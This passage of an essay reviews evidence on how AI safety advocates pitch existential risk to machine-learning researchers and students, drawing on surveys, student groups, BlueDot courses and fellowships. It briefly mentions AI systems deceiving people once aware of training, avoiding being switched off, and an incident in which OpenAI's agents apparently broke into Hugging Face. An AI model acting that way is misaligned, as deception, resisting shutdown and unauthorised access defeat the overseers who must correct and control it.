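| 4 | John Schulman, *Frequent arguments about alignment* | 7 |
| 5 | Stuart Russell, *Of Myths and Moonshine* | 1 |
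| 6 | Paul Christiano, *Current work in AI Alignment* (talk) | 5 |
| 7 | Ajeya Cotra, *Why alignment could be hard with modern deep learning* | 4 |
| 8 | Joe Carlsmith, *Existential Risk from Power-Seeking AI* (talk) | 3 |

Steinhardt is a machine-learning researcher and Carlsmith a philosopher. In their written comments, participants asked to hear from AI researchers and to see empirical evidence. They repeatedly complained that the material was too philosophical or speculative, or that it dwelt on existential risk and fear. Gates and Burns concluded that the field needed more short technical introductions and more lists of problems that researchers could start on immediately. They also noted that effective altruists like the three lowest-ranked items, so organisers who choose readings by their own taste may pick ones that researchers rank low.

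The ranking is much weaker evidence about openness itself, because the materials differed in author, style and length, and participants could see the authors' names. Still, a frank statement about extinction didn't prevent a good rating. Participants ranked Gates's own talk second after watching or reading its first 48 minutes, in which Gates makes the case for existential risk and describes it as "the death of all humanity". They may have been polite because Gates was running the study, and they may also have liked hearing what other machine-learning researchers thought, which takes up the second half.

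The fixed order is another problem, because people saw Carlsmith's talk right after the essays they liked best, and a different order might have changed the ratings of both. The sample is also small enough for chance to affect the results. For liking alone, Steinhardt averaged 5.7 and Gates 5.4, and a commenter calculated that a gap at least that large would appear about 29% of the time if there were no real difference. That figure is only a rough guide, because the calculation assumes that different people gave the two sets of ratings, when the same people gave both.

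Liking a piece is also different from being persuaded by it. Another commenter asked how much each piece had changed people's views on existential risk, which the pilot didn't measure. A researcher could find a talk irritating and still remember its argument a month later, or enjoy an essay and do nothing about it.

### Hobbhahn's conversations

Marius Hobbhahn, then a PhD student in Tübingen, Germany, compared conversation openings less formally. His *Lessons learned from talking to >100 academics about AI safety* (2022) draws on 100 to 200 conversations, mostly with other PhD students. He counts everything from small chats to invited talks, and many of the conversations began at a poster he had put up at events for doctoral students.

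Hobbhahn found most people more open to the subject than he had expected, but they were less likely to take him seriously when he opened with existential risk. They tended to think he wanted to signal something about himself, or that he was asking them to act on a tiny chance of an enormous disaster (philosophers call this Pascal's mugging). More people found the topic interesting when he opened with how hard it is to control AI systems or to understand their inner workings. He eventually stopped bringing up existential risk unless someone asked about it.

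He sympathises with the sceptics. When people tell him that nuclear power stations or fertiliser overuse will end civilisation, he tends to doubt them because he can't think of a detailed way for it to happen. If he is right that this is why researchers are sceptical, a pitch that opens with extinction gives listeners the conclusion before they have any way to judge it. A speaker could instead explain the mechanism first and still mention extinction a few minutes later, without waiting to be asked.

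Hobbhahn's technical openings were not especially mild. One was that AI systems may have an incentive to deceive people once the systems understand that they are in training. In another, he asked listeners to consider how good GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, already was, and then to imagine a successor ten years later that nobody understood or could control. People often replied that somebody should work on this. His experience therefore supports describing a serious danger in technical terms rather than presenting the field as routine quality control.

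Even people who agreed with Hobbhahn rarely changed what they did. Many asked how they could contribute, but they were often more interested in describing their existing research as AI safety than in changing it. Hobbhahn admits that he once did the same. He explained why some people work on the problem, without trying to persuade anyone, and suggested topics close to the listener's own. To someone working on reinforcement learning, which trains systems by reward, he might suggest research on how to design the reward. He knows of people who entered the field after talking to him. He also thinks it is useful for academics to see the subject as reasonable even if they never join, because they review papers and make funding decisions.

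Students were the most receptive of the people Hobbhahn spoke to, and postdocs and professors were the most dismissive. He suggests several reasons, including that senior people's status depends on their current field and that they have seen earlier waves of excitement about AI come to nothing. He spoke to only a handful of professors, though, and some of them were intrigued.

All of this rests on one man's impressions. He doesn't count how many people reacted in each way, and he chose how to open each conversation. His conversations also became easier over about three years, as he gained experience and AI systems improved. If he opened with existential risk mostly in the early years, that opening will seem less effective than it was. Listeners also differ. A commenter who had discussed AI safety with 30 to 50 academics said that the conservatives often responded well to arguments about existential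 risk, while those on the left were more interested in bias, unemployment and concentrated power.

### Four readings assigned at random

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) is the study closest to an experiment. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of them NeurIPS authors, and received 111 responses, about two-thirds of them from academics. Respondents rated their agreement with nine statements, read a short text, and then rated the statements again.

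A computer assigned each person one of four texts. One, by Russell, who co-wrote a leading AI textbook, summarised the fear that AI will pursue the wrong goals. Bill Joy's essay *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us* warned about technology in general. An extract from Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* told a vivid story about the near future. The fourth, a Wired article about preventing malicious use of AI, was the baseline because it mentioned neither AGI nor existential risk.

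Opinions moved slightly towards concern, but Field found no statistically significant difference between the readings. People tended to find Russell's text the most plausible. At face value, the result suggests that a dramatic warning will neither convert researchers nor drive them away.

The study was too small to settle either question. Only 87 people reached the last part of the survey, after the reading, or about 22 per text. Answers to a typical statement had a standard deviation of about 1.2 points on the five-point scale. With groups that small, a standard test has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it is at least about one full point (2.8 × 1.2 × √(2/22)). Comparing how much each person changed would be more sensitive, but could still miss a moderate effect. Some of the 24 people who dropped out may also have been annoyed by the reading.

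The answers that people gave before reading anything are more informative. Means run from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

| Statement | Agree | Mean, safety researchers | Mean, academics | Mean, industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |
| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
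| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 42% | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |

The 77% agreement that researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks is encouraging for anyone who wants to raise severe risks with them. But "catastrophic" covers far more than extinction, and agreeing with the statement commits nobody to doing anything. Since 43% also thought such risks overstated, at least about a fifth of respondents must have agreed with both statements. That position is sensible, since an engineer can believe that people exaggerate the danger of bridges collapsing and still expect bridge designers to think about it.

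Field also asked about technical terms such as instrumental convergence, the tendency of systems with very different goals to pursue the same intermediate aims, like staying switched on. About 63% had never heard of the term or had only heard of it, and 21% knew it well or fairly well. (The paper's abstract says that only 21% had heard of it, which does not match the detailed results.) People who knew the term were less likely to think the risks overstated, and Field suggests that much scepticism may come from unfamiliarity with the research.

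The data don't fully support that explanation. The correlation was −0.23, so familiarity with the term accounts for only about 5% of the variation in answers. People who are already worried also have more reason to learn the vocabulary. About ten respondents were safety researchers, mostly recruited through a safety fellowship in Cambridge. They knew the terms and were far more worried than everyone else, so they may account for a good part of the correlation. Among Gates's interviewees, who included very few safety researchers, those who had heard of alignment were only a little more likely to accept the argument about designers' intentions.

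### Do they dislike the wording or the argument?

Even if a gentler introduction gets a better hearing from researchers, it might also lead them to work on problems that matter less for existential risk, as a commenter on the Gates and Burns pilot pointed out. Hobbhahn's academics who wanted to rename their research are an example. If someone who studies why image classifiers fail in fog hears that AI safety is about reliability, she can fairly conclude that she already works on it.

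How much is lost depends on which problems also apply to more capable systems. Gates thought that most research on present-day risks would not apply well to those systems, though work on robustness might apply better than current work on fairness. An organiser who agrees can keep the gentle opening and be specific about the problem, as Hobbhahn tried to be.

Another commenter on the pilot objected that looking for the most appealing materials assumes the arguments are correct and only the framing needs work. Many researchers in the pilot seemed familiar with the basic ideas but unconvinced, and the commenter found it suspicious that people outside effective altruism got so little intellectual credit. Gates replied that the interviews had explored researchers' reasons for disagreeing. Another reply was that researchers may have different goals from effective altruists, and that someone concerned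 mainly with their own interests might rationally keep working on AI even if the risk were high.

Much of the evidence supports the objection. The people who told Gates that testing would catch dangerous systems were disputing a factual claim, and a change of tone would not answer them. Some of Field's respondents also disputed the facts when he asked what they had found implausible. One complained of "no evidence, just the usual dramatic narrativization of events", and others said trends in computing can't simply be extended into the future. But Hobbhahn thought most dismissals came from a general feeling about the subject rather than worked-out replies, though he calls himself heavily biased on this point.

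Both can be true, because the studies measured different things. Wording seems to affect whether researchers enjoy a text or take a speaker seriously. Their beliefs hardly changed after one short reading, whereas about half of Gates's interviewees reported a lasting effect after a long conversation in which somebody answered their objections. A recruiter who wants researchers to judge for themselves which problems matter most has to persuade them with arguments, which probably takes more than one meeting.

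To separate the effect of the wording from that of the argument, a study would have to give researchers two versions of the same text, with the same author and length, only one of which names extinction in its first line. It would then have to record who signs up for a workshop or starts a project. No published study seems to have done this with machine-learning researchers. Kestin and Soares asked a Harvard audience for its probability of an existential catastrophe immediately before and after a talk, but the event was public and had no comparison talk.

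### What has changed since 2022

Gates's interviews and Hobbhahn's conversations took place before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and the pilot dates from the same year, so all three are now mainly of historical interest. When researchers told Gates that they couldn't see AGI coming from current progress, they had GPT-3 in mind. Gates conceded then that no existing system tried to avoid being switched off, and thought none could yet reason well enough to do so. A speaker in 2026 can point to much more evidence, including the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. Researchers who wanted evidence from real systems may react differently now, but nobody has gone back to ask them.

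More recent work shows that researchers still rarely raise existential risk unprompted. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, report the survey behind the 3% figure mentioned earlier. They emailed 99,516 researchers who had published AI papers in June and July 2024 and analysed 4,260 responses. Asked what one thing worried them most, 3.4% gave an answer about existential risk, compared with 10.6% for malicious use, 8.8% for misinformation and 5.1% for hype. Adding every answer about alignment and control, advanced AI, disempowerment or unspecified safety brings the total to at most 12%.

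These answers help to explain the reactions Hobbhahn met. A speaker who opens with extinction raises a concern that few listeners would rank first, and some will hear it as part of the hype that already annoys them. The answers varied with expectations about AGI, as they had in Gates's interviews. Among researchers who thought AGI inevitable, 5% worried most about existential risk or alignment and 2% about hype, compared with 1% and 10% among those who did not.

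O'Donovan and colleagues argue that surveys which ask for the probability of extinction hide the variety of researchers' concerns. Some researchers refuse to take part in them. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, told Scientific American that he declined the 2023 AI Impacts survey after reading the questions, many of which he thought came from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk" perspective. Katja Grace, who leads that survey, says in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that misunderstandings have led people to underestimate how robust its methods are. Refusals like Dietterich's are still a problem for anyone studying reactions to extinction, because the people who react worst may be missing from the results. Field's survey could have the same problem, since about 90% of those invited did not answer.

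Researchers at the leading AI companies seem to talk about these matters much more freely than academics do. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 about the automation of AI research and a possible "intelligence explosion". In such an explosion, each generation of AI builds a better one faster than the last until the process no longer needs people. Twenty of the researchers named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. All but two were comfortable discussing, or at least speculating about, an intelligence explosion, although many doubted that growth would be explosive.

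Those numbers are weak evidence about the profession as a whole. The team found the 182 people it invited through papers on self-improving AI, related workshops and personal contacts, including some from a programme that trains alignment researchers. People who had never thought about the subject, or who found it absurd, were unlikely to be in the sample.

Participants described different reactions in companies and universities. Every participant at a leading company reported regular internal discussions of AI improving itself, and said these were encouraged. One had been impressed that the company's leaders raised the worries themselves. A PhD student said that anyone who brings up such ideas in a university risks being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot", and a professor described scepticism as part of academic culture. Some participants thought the difference arose because company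 researchers had seen faster progress at first hand. More sceptical participants said that companies have reason to exaggerate to impress investors, and others noted that people who believe in rapid progress tend to leave universities for these companies.

The advice to open with a technical problem came largely from encounters with academics, so it probably suits a university seminar better than a meeting at an AI company, where people may already have discussed the worst outcomes with each other. The subject is also becoming more respectable in universities. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter et al., September 2026) takes up the same scenario. Its co-authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, Jack Clark of Anthropic and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, along with professors at Toronto, Oxford and Berkeley. Hobbhahn found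 in 2022 that PhD students and postdocs tended to take papers seriously but not blog posts, and a speaker who wants to raise the subject with them can now cite this paper.

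## What student groups and introductory courses tell newcomers

Students were the most receptive people Hobbhahn talked to. Many students first hear about AI safety from a university group or a free online course, and the organisers have written frank accounts of what they told newcomers and how many people came. Most opened with technical problems or AI's general effects on society, and introduced existential risk later.

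### Harvard and MIT in 2022

The Harvard AI Safety Team started in 2022 as a club for undergraduates who were considering a career in alignment. Its organisers focused the website and meetings on research and limited general discussion of existential risk. They wanted students to see AI safety as one of the most interesting problems, as well as an important one. They also expected research to give members skills and some credibility with employers, and to create a healthier atmosphere than just talking about frightening things. Within three months the club had more than 15 active members, nearly all of them seriously considering careers in the field.

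But the club drew on a semester of earlier outreach that was openly about existential risk, with reading groups, weekly dinners and free copies of *The Precipice*, a book on the subject. The organisers credited much of their success to this outreach, because it let them write individually to people they knew were interested, nearly all of whom joined. A commenter who liked presenting alignment simply as an interesting problem wondered whether that approach had worked at Harvard only because the other outreach came first.

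That autumn the Harvard team and a sister group, MIT AI Alignment, tried the technical-first pitch on a much larger audience. They advertised on the mailing lists of advanced computer science and mathematics classes, reworded their messages for each audience, and asked members to write to their friends. They presented alignment as a set of unusual technical problems that also happened to matter a great deal. More than 230 people applied to a weekly introductory reading group and about 130 enrolled. About 60 were still attending towards the end of term.

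The organisers concluded that the pitch had worked and that other groups should copy it. The numbers are impressive for two groups that began the term with about 15 regulars between them, but the pitch was only one of many things they did well. Nearly all the discussion leaders had done research on their group's topic. Participants did the reading during the meetings, where food was provided, and more than a dozen organisers each gave over ten hours a week. The MIT programmes used the same pitch as the Harvard ones, in the same city, but lost far more people. The organisers suspected that the cause was the lack of an office at MIT, a later start, fewer friends taking part together, or a local dislike of reading groups.

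They also regretted taking so long to reach the technical material. Many participants liked research on the inner workings of models best, but it came in the seventh and eighth weeks, after many others had left. This fits the case for opening with technical problems, though those who left earlier may have wanted something else.

Neither group hid existential risk. The organisers thought it important for members to discuss what advanced AI could mean for humanity, and the standard curriculum they adapted had a section on existential risk. Some people who advised new groups in 2022 went further and suggested leaving "existential risk" and "artificial general intelligence" out of the publicity to make the course look more mainstream. A student who answered such an advert would still learn about existential risk within a few weeks, but only after signing up.

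### Harvard's later mission statement

The AI Safety Student Team at Harvard has since become much more explicit. It says on its website that its mission is to reduce catastrophic risks from AI. It warns of chemical and biological weapons, of people gradually losing the ability to steer events, and of an AI with the wrong goals that "could seek to defeat humanity". It ends by quoting the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement on the risk of extinction.

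The one-sentence statement signed by hundreds of experts has probably made it easier for students to be open about extinction risk. In 2022 a club that warned of extinction had to do so largely on its own authority, but now it can quote the statement. However, people who read a group's mission statement have usually gone looking for the group. When the organisers email computer science students, they may still begin with a technical problem.

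In a 2024 survey of Harvard undergraduates, about 40% agreed that the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. If a student group there opened with this claim, a large minority of its audience would already agree. But agreeing that something should be a priority is much easier than giving up an evening a week for it, and the survey doesn't show whether an extinction-first pitch would put off the other 60%. The result does weaken the argument that organisers have to avoid the subject to seem normal.

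### Georgia Tech and British Columbia

Two groups that reported on the 2024–25 academic year had the advantage of recruiting after ChatGPT had made AI familiar. Georgia Tech's AI Safety Initiative recruited through a six-week technical course based on one by BlueDot Impact, a nonprofit whose courses many student groups adapt. It estimated that more than 90% of its current organisers and engaged members had taken the course, but fewer than 20% of those who took it became engaged members.

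The Georgia Tech organisers were blunter with other audiences. They showed members of Congress how to get ChatGPT to give information about biological weapons, which they said also raised the group's standing on campus. They gave a conference talk against releasing the most advanced models for anyone to download. Somebody later called the talk "provocative", but the organisers found most of the audience surprisingly receptive. They also ran a role-playing exercise about a rapid advance in AI. It was one of the few things that attracted senior faculty, though some of them found its assumptions ridiculous.

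The University of British Columbia's group in Vancouver began with a broader message. Lucy and Josh write in *Lessons learned from starting an AI safety university group* that the founders' own concerns ranged from extinction to deepfakes. The founders decided to welcome people with any of these concerns but emphasise catastrophic and existential risk. More than 50 people came to the launch, about 50 took part in programmes during the year, and over 150 joined the group's online chat.

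| | Harvard and MIT, autumn 2022 | Georgia Tech, 2024–25 | British Columbia, autumn 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main message | Interesting technical problems | A technical course | A wide range of harms from AI |
| Applications to the introductory course | More than 230 | More than 160 | 58 |
| Places | About 130 | 16 groups of six to eight | 32 |
| Later involvement | About 60 still attending late in the term | Fewer than 20% became engaged members | 22 answered a survey in session 1, and 16 in session 7 |

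The Vancouver founders hadn't foreseen that their broad message would leave the people who cared most about extinction consistently outnumbered, with most members wanting to hear more about present-day harms. Lucy and Josh call this a tug-of-war. They later focused their programmes on extreme risks, but weren't sure how well members took the change. They advise founders who want to work on catastrophic risks to start with a small group that already shares this focus and expand afterwards. The Harvard club had done roughly this, since its first members came from outreach about existential risk.

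The message affected who joined, though the university also played a part. Lucy and Josh describe the university as socially liberal, with many students already worried about bias and discrimination. A narrower message might have attracted people more interested in extinction risk, or it might have attracted fewer people.

The group also tried to measure whether its introductory course changed career plans, which few others have done. Participants rated their agreement with the statement "I intend to pursue a career mitigating global catastrophic risks from advanced AI" on a five-point scale. The average was 3.41 among 22 people in the first session and 3.69 among 16 in the seventh. Because the answers were anonymous, nobody can tell whether individuals changed their minds. If the six missing people had averaged about 2.7 in the first session, their absence would explain the whole increase.

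Josh started out believing that AI had a double-digit percentage chance of causing extinction within a decade, and that many students would change their plans once they heard strong arguments. He was surprised that so few did, although about seven former participants now work in AI safety. His explanations include fierce competition for paid posts, the lack of any significant AI safety organisation nearby, pressure from families and finances, and the months or years it can take for such an argument to sink in. Changing the poster's opening sentence would do little about most of these obstacles.

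An organiser at the University of Chicago reported that three students there had left university, and thought that those most serious about having an effect before AI transforms everything tend to leave. The organiser considered such short timelines less likely than most organisers do, and thought it made sense to help the students who stayed to prepare for a future at least five years off. Organisers at Georgia Tech planned to spend less time training new undergraduates, partly because they expected some of what they worried about to happen soon. A group that tells students how urgent it thinks the problem is will influence decisions such as whether to leave university, so it should also tell them how uncertain the timing is.

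### Should groups imitate career clubs?

Another proposal is to change what groups offer students as well as what they tell them. A former head of marketing for Columbia University's effective altruism group recalled that an attractive poster, which in effect invited people to come and talk about AI, brought in applicants but not talented machine-learning students. He thought ambitious students wanted to build their careers, and pointed to Machine Learning at Berkeley, a club whose 50 members each spend 15 unpaid hours a week on projects and courses. It accepts only about 7% of applicants. Organisers at the University of Southern California tried something similar with a course that introduced existential risk but consisted largely of technical projects. In its first semester, it attracted 30 students with strong backgrounds in machine learning.

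An organiser from Oxford objected that early research projects make it hard to tell who cares about safety. Machine-learning students want research experience wherever they can get it, so a group might end up training people who go on to do capabilities work. The Oxford group therefore made students take an introductory course first. The proposer replied that a group could run a demanding technical course before the projects and watch how much each participant cared about safety. He also suggested talking about AI risk openly and often at social events, which he thought might achieve most of what was needed. His proposal combines an advert about careers with a good deal of openness about AI risk once people join. It enlarges the pool of applicants and relies on the programme to identify or change their motives.

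### How BlueDot describes the risk

BlueDot's courses are probably the most common formal introduction to the field, and its wording has changed several times. In *Applications open for AGI Safety Fundamentals*, which advertised a course starting in February 2023, BlueDot told applicants they would meet others who were excited to "help mitigate risks from future AI systems", but didn't indicate how large those risks might be. The page for the October 2024 round, AI Safety Fundamentals' *AI Alignment Course*, opened with unanswered questions about how to make AI controllable and interpretable. The course's main focus on catastrophic risks first came up further down, in a list of things the course was not.

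Two months later Adam Jones, then on BlueDot's staff, gave participants a much fuller explanation in *Why we run our AI safety courses* (Jones, 2024). He defined a catastrophe as something comparable to more than a billion deaths and told readers that BlueDot thought they could help prevent one: "That's why you're taking this course". He acknowledged that AI already discriminates against people and helps fraudsters, but BlueDot gave these harms less attention because far more people work on them and society can usually recover. Anyone could read this online, but Jones was addressing people who had already enrolled.

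In 2025 BlueDot Impact redesigned its courses around the idea of layered protection, in which one safeguard can still prevent disaster if another fails. Its *Course portfolio vision* called for treaty negotiators, biosecurity experts and economists as well as alignment researchers. Loss of control to AI became one danger among several. An older syllabus for *AGI Strategy*, the course most people now start with, offered a choice of units on concentration of power, gradual disempowerment, pandemics and infrastructure collapse. The newer syllabus has a section titled "Loss of Control" alongside others on authoritarianism and biological misuse, and includes a question about how to respond to the Hugging Face incident.

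The public pages remain less specific. BlueDot Impact's page for *AGI Strategy* refers to "catastrophic harm", and its bluntest warnings come from people BlueDot quotes, such as Google's Sundar Pichai on humanity losing control of the technology. BlueDot pitches *Technical AI Safety* at researchers and engineers who want to find open problems and jobs that suit them. For its beginners' course, *The Future of AI*, it promises to explain what AI means for "your life, your community, and the world". None of the three pages uses the word "extinction".

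Jones's threshold of a billion deaths is well short of extinction, so "catastrophic" is accurate, and it would be unfair to call its use concealment. But people also use the word for disasters a thousand times smaller, and a newcomer who reads only the advert can't tell which kind BlueDot means.

Other courses show that organisers have a choice. *AI Safety, Ethics and Society Course*, which advertised a round for July to October 2024, listed large-scale accidents, misuse and loss of control. In Leaf's *Course curriculum*, one lesson is titled "Could AI wipe out humanity?" and the next covers what experts think about extinction this century. Organisers can be open about extinction without asking newcomers to accept a conclusion on the first day if they raise the question and then turn to the disagreement among experts.

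### Who takes BlueDot's courses and what they do next

The most detailed figures on careers concern the course that BlueDot's founders ran in 2022. According to BlueDot Impact's *2022 AI Alignment course impact*, 450 people applied and 342 received places. BlueDot estimated that 18 of them were already working on AI safety at the time. By early 2024 it counted 123 doing so roughly full-time.

But 85 of those 105 had written on their application forms that they wanted to work in AI safety. BlueDot believes the course helped them find useful roles sooner. The other 20 had other plans or none, and BlueDot judged that most of them would not have entered the field without the course. The course cost about £440 per student and around £150,000 in total, or roughly £7,500 for each of the 20. That is cheap if BlueDot is right about them, but its staff based this judgement on application forms, online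 profiles and a survey of former participants, and interest in AI grew greatly over the same two years.

Most applicants had also heard about the course from someone they trusted. Jones (2024), in *Getting good people retrospective (AI Alignment March 2024)*, reports that 60% of those accepted for a later round came through a recommendation. A fifth of those accepted came through the effective altruism community and 15% through 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice. Many had therefore probably heard the argument about existential risk before they saw BlueDot's own messaging.

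BlueDot accepted 63% of applicants who came from LessWrong, a forum where people discuss AI risk at length, and 30% of that group submitted a high-quality project. For 80,000 Hours, the figures were 58% and 16%. Of the applicants who came through LinkedIn adverts, BlueDot accepted only 14%. A third of those accepted dropped out, compared with 17% overall, and none submitted a high-quality project.

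Jones suggests that people from LessWrong and 80,000 Hours were more likely to share BlueDot's view of the problem and to have thought about how they could help. This fits the idea that people who already care about existential risk make better recruits. But LessWrong users are also used to doing small research projects and writing them up, and BlueDot partly defined a strong participant as one who submitted a good project. Too few suitable people came through the adverts for Jones to tell which wording worked best. Early signs from the next round were that BlueDot did at least ten times better per dollar on LinkedIn, so the earlier poor results may have been due more to how BlueDot first advertised there than to the people on LinkedIn.

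Results also varied by career stage. PhD students were the most likely to submit a high-quality project, at 27%, while professionals attended an average of 7.6 sessions and undergraduates 5.9. *AI Alignment June 2024 course retrospective* (Jones, 2024) reports that in the following round, half of the participants completed a project and 67% attended the eighth session. Many people therefore stay to the end of a fairly demanding course, but these figures don't show whether a franker advert would have kept more of them.

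BlueDot Impact now makes larger claims with less detail. It advertises on its home page that 25% of graduates "land impactful roles" within six months. In *Do AI safety talent programmes work?*, Thomas-Walters (2026) objects that BlueDot doesn't define such a role, give the number of people behind the percentage or explain how it calculated the figure. She audited 17 programmes, including BlueDot, and found that none had published a comparison of participants with similar people who did not take part.

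The comparison matters more because BlueDot Impact selects people who are likely to succeed anyway. Its guidance for applicants, *Is the AGI Strategy course right for you?*, asks whether they will act fully on the course within six months, and prefers people who are already applying for jobs, writing or building things. That is a sensible way to fill limited places, but it makes a high success rate weak evidence that either the teaching or the message works.

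### Choosing arguments because they persuade

An organiser who wants newcomers to work on AI safety has a reason to use whatever argument persuades them, sound or not. Some people in the field raised this concern as student groups multiplied in 2022 and 2023. Many organisers are not experts in machine learning, so they can't always tell a good argument from an appealing one. Their students may finish a course convinced that AI is dangerous without being able to explain why, or without having heard a strong objection.

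The Harvard and MIT organisers replaced readings when the first groups to use them got little out of them, and BlueDot also adjusts its curriculum in response to feedback. This is ordinary good teaching, but such feedback mostly shows whether a text is clear and enjoyable, and a text can be both while its argument is mistaken. After several rounds of revision, a course may contain the most persuasive version of a mistaken argument.

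One suggested remedy was to use material closer to present-day AI, such as *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* in place of Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. A commenter doubted that examples from simple systems made the newer text more rigorous. Another thought organisers should write out each argument in full, look for the step that fails, and ask someone who knows machine learning whether current systems behave as claimed. A third, like Nanda, thought even a 1% chance of extinction was worth reducing and so saw less need for balance, though this doesn't strengthen a weak argument for a higher probability.

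Jones's essay for BlueDot makes a simple case that suggests more than it proves. He correctly calculates that a 1% chance of a billion deaths amounts to 10 million expected deaths, but Millwood's objection to Nanda applies here too, because the calculation leaves out how much a student's work could reduce the risk. Jones also attributes the well-known 5% estimate to the median author at two machine-learning conferences, when it is the median among only those authors who answered the survey.

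Technical-first pitches can also mislead, by attracting students to elegant problems whose solution would not make a dangerous system safer. Courses can guard against both mistakes by showing students the disagreement early. The newer BlueDot syllabus has a session on objections. *AI Safety Course Intro Blog* (2025), the opening post for another course, showed students a chart of forecasts for the next decade that ran from utopia to catastrophe. It also gave them a reason to be wary of every forecaster on the chart by citing Paul Christiano's earlier estimate that AI had a less than 8% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025.

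### Nobody has compared the pitches at random

None of these groups or courses randomly assigned newcomers to different pitches. The Harvard and MIT organisers sometimes gave different readings to different sections, but they were looking for clearer texts and did not test how to advertise. All the groups changed several things at once, and they recruited in different years at universities of very different sizes. The founders in Vancouver thought free dinners might explain why so many of their participants stayed.

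Thomas-Walters proposes comparing applicants who narrowly won a place with those who narrowly missed one. This would be an easy way to estimate what a course adds, because programmes already have the scores and could look up most people's later jobs online. It would not help programmes choose between an extinction-first and a technical-first pitch, since both groups would have answered the same advert.

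A group could test the pitches fairly by splitting a mailing list at random and sending each half a different opening. Department newsletters were the Vancouver group's most effective way of reaching students, so a large university could run this test almost for free. In the invented example used earlier to compare the two pitches, 10% of students applied after one message and 4% after the other. A test with about 280 students per message would have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. In the same example, 2% and 2.4% of the students reached went on to reduce severe risks, and detecting that difference would take about 21,000 students per message and several years of waiting. A single group could soon learn which message attracts more applicants, but it would have to pool its results with many others to learn which produces more people who reduce the risk.

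## How fellowships advertise and select for concern about existential risk

Fellowships have fewer places than introductory courses and spend far more on each person, so a badly filled place costs them more. Some ask applicants what worries them about AI. Three programmes that recruited in 2026 described the purpose of similar work in different terms. LASR Labs (London AI Safety Research Labs) puts people in teams of three or four for 13 weeks of full-time research. SPAR (the Supervised Program for Alignment Research) pairs part-time participants with mentors online for three months. MATS (Machine Alignment, Transparency and Security) places about 120 fellows at a time with about 100 mentors, mostly in Berkeley and London.

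### The wording of three adverts

LASR Labs is the most open of the three about existential risk. In its advert for summer 2026, it described itself as "focused on reducing the risk of existential risk from advanced AI" and promised that every project would aim to reduce "X-risk" (existential risk). It used both phrases again in its advert for winter 2027.

Those adverts appeared on a forum for effective altruists, most of whom already know the argument. *Apply to LASR Labs by March 30th!* (Nawab, 2026), an email to the Women in Machine Learning mailing list, instead advertised the summer round as a programme in "technical AI safety" and didn't mention existential risk. It stressed the £11,000 stipend, the jobs alumni had found and the papers a leading conference had accepted. Hobbhahn's experience with academics suggests that this technical-first pitch suits the audience. Anyone who looked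 up the programme could easily find the franker advert.

SPAR invited people to work on "ensuring transformative AI goes well". Transformative AI usually means AI that changes society about as much as the industrial revolution did. SPAR's phrase covers preventing mass unemployment as well as preventing extinction, so a newcomer can't tell from it which worries the organisers more. The organisers may have kept it broad deliberately, since the round had more than 130 projects and included biosecurity for the first time.

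For its summer 2026 round, MATS described its purpose as "reducing risks from unaligned AI". For the autumn round, it offered a fellowship in "alignment, security, and governance" and wrote of "risks from powerful AI". The newer phrase also covers AI that obeys a terrorist, which fits the new track on biological risks. The headline on the MATS home page, "Advance your career in AI alignment & security", appeals to ambition. But MATS tells applicants that it wants people who seek more than "a general career in AI" and that its only goal is to reduce catastrophic risks.

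| | Purpose, as worded in 2026 | Applicants and places | Later work |
|---|---|---|---|
| LASR Labs | "existential risk from advanced AI" | No figures in its adverts | 90% of alumni in AI safety or security |
| SPAR | "ensuring transformative AI goes well" | Over 2,000 applicants and 400 participants per round | Examples, without a rate |
| MATS | "risks from unaligned AI", later "risks from powerful AI" | 2,203 applicants and 126 offers (5.7%) in summer 2026 | 80% of those who finished before 2025 in AI safety or security |

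The MATS application figures come from MATS's *B1 — How many applicants made it to each stage?*, and those for SPAR come from a job advert by Kairos, which runs SPAR. Kairos has since said it expects to accept well over 500 people in a single round. A SPAR applicant's chances depend heavily on how many projects she applies to. According to SPAR's *Advice for applying*, 13% of people who applied to one or two projects in autumn 2025 got a place, compared with 33% of those who applied to six to ten. Some of that gap may be because keener or better qualified people apply to more projects.

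LASR names existential risk in its advert and reports the highest share of alumni working in the field, but the advert's wording may have had no effect on that share. The programmes differ in length, pay, location and teaching, and each counts its own successes. Ryan Kidd, who runs MATS, said in The Cognitive Revolution's *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community* that MATS's 80% figure includes independent researchers living on grants. A further alumni survey covered only the 123 people who chose to respond, and MATS treats its results as an upper bound. LASR's 90% figure also combines people who may have read very different adverts. The adverts also lack the comparison with similar non-participants that Thomas-Walters proposes.

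Many applicants also know what these programmes are for before they see an advert. In 2023, 381 people told MATS how they had heard of its summer programme, and most named AI safety or effective altruist sources. They probably took "transformative AI" and "existential risk" to mean much the same thing. The choice of words matters more on a list like Women in Machine Learning, where many readers won't know what the phrases imply.

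### Why MATS wanted people who feared catastrophe

In May 2023, critics of field-building complained that it trained people who would go on to make AI more powerful. MATS answered that it designed its outreach and selection to attract people who wanted to reduce global catastrophic risk. It advertised mainly by word of mouth and on forums and job boards they already used. It also deliberately made the programme less attractive than comparable ones in industry. Fellows received much less than they could have earned as interns at a technology company, and the application required "earnest engagement with complex AI safety questions".

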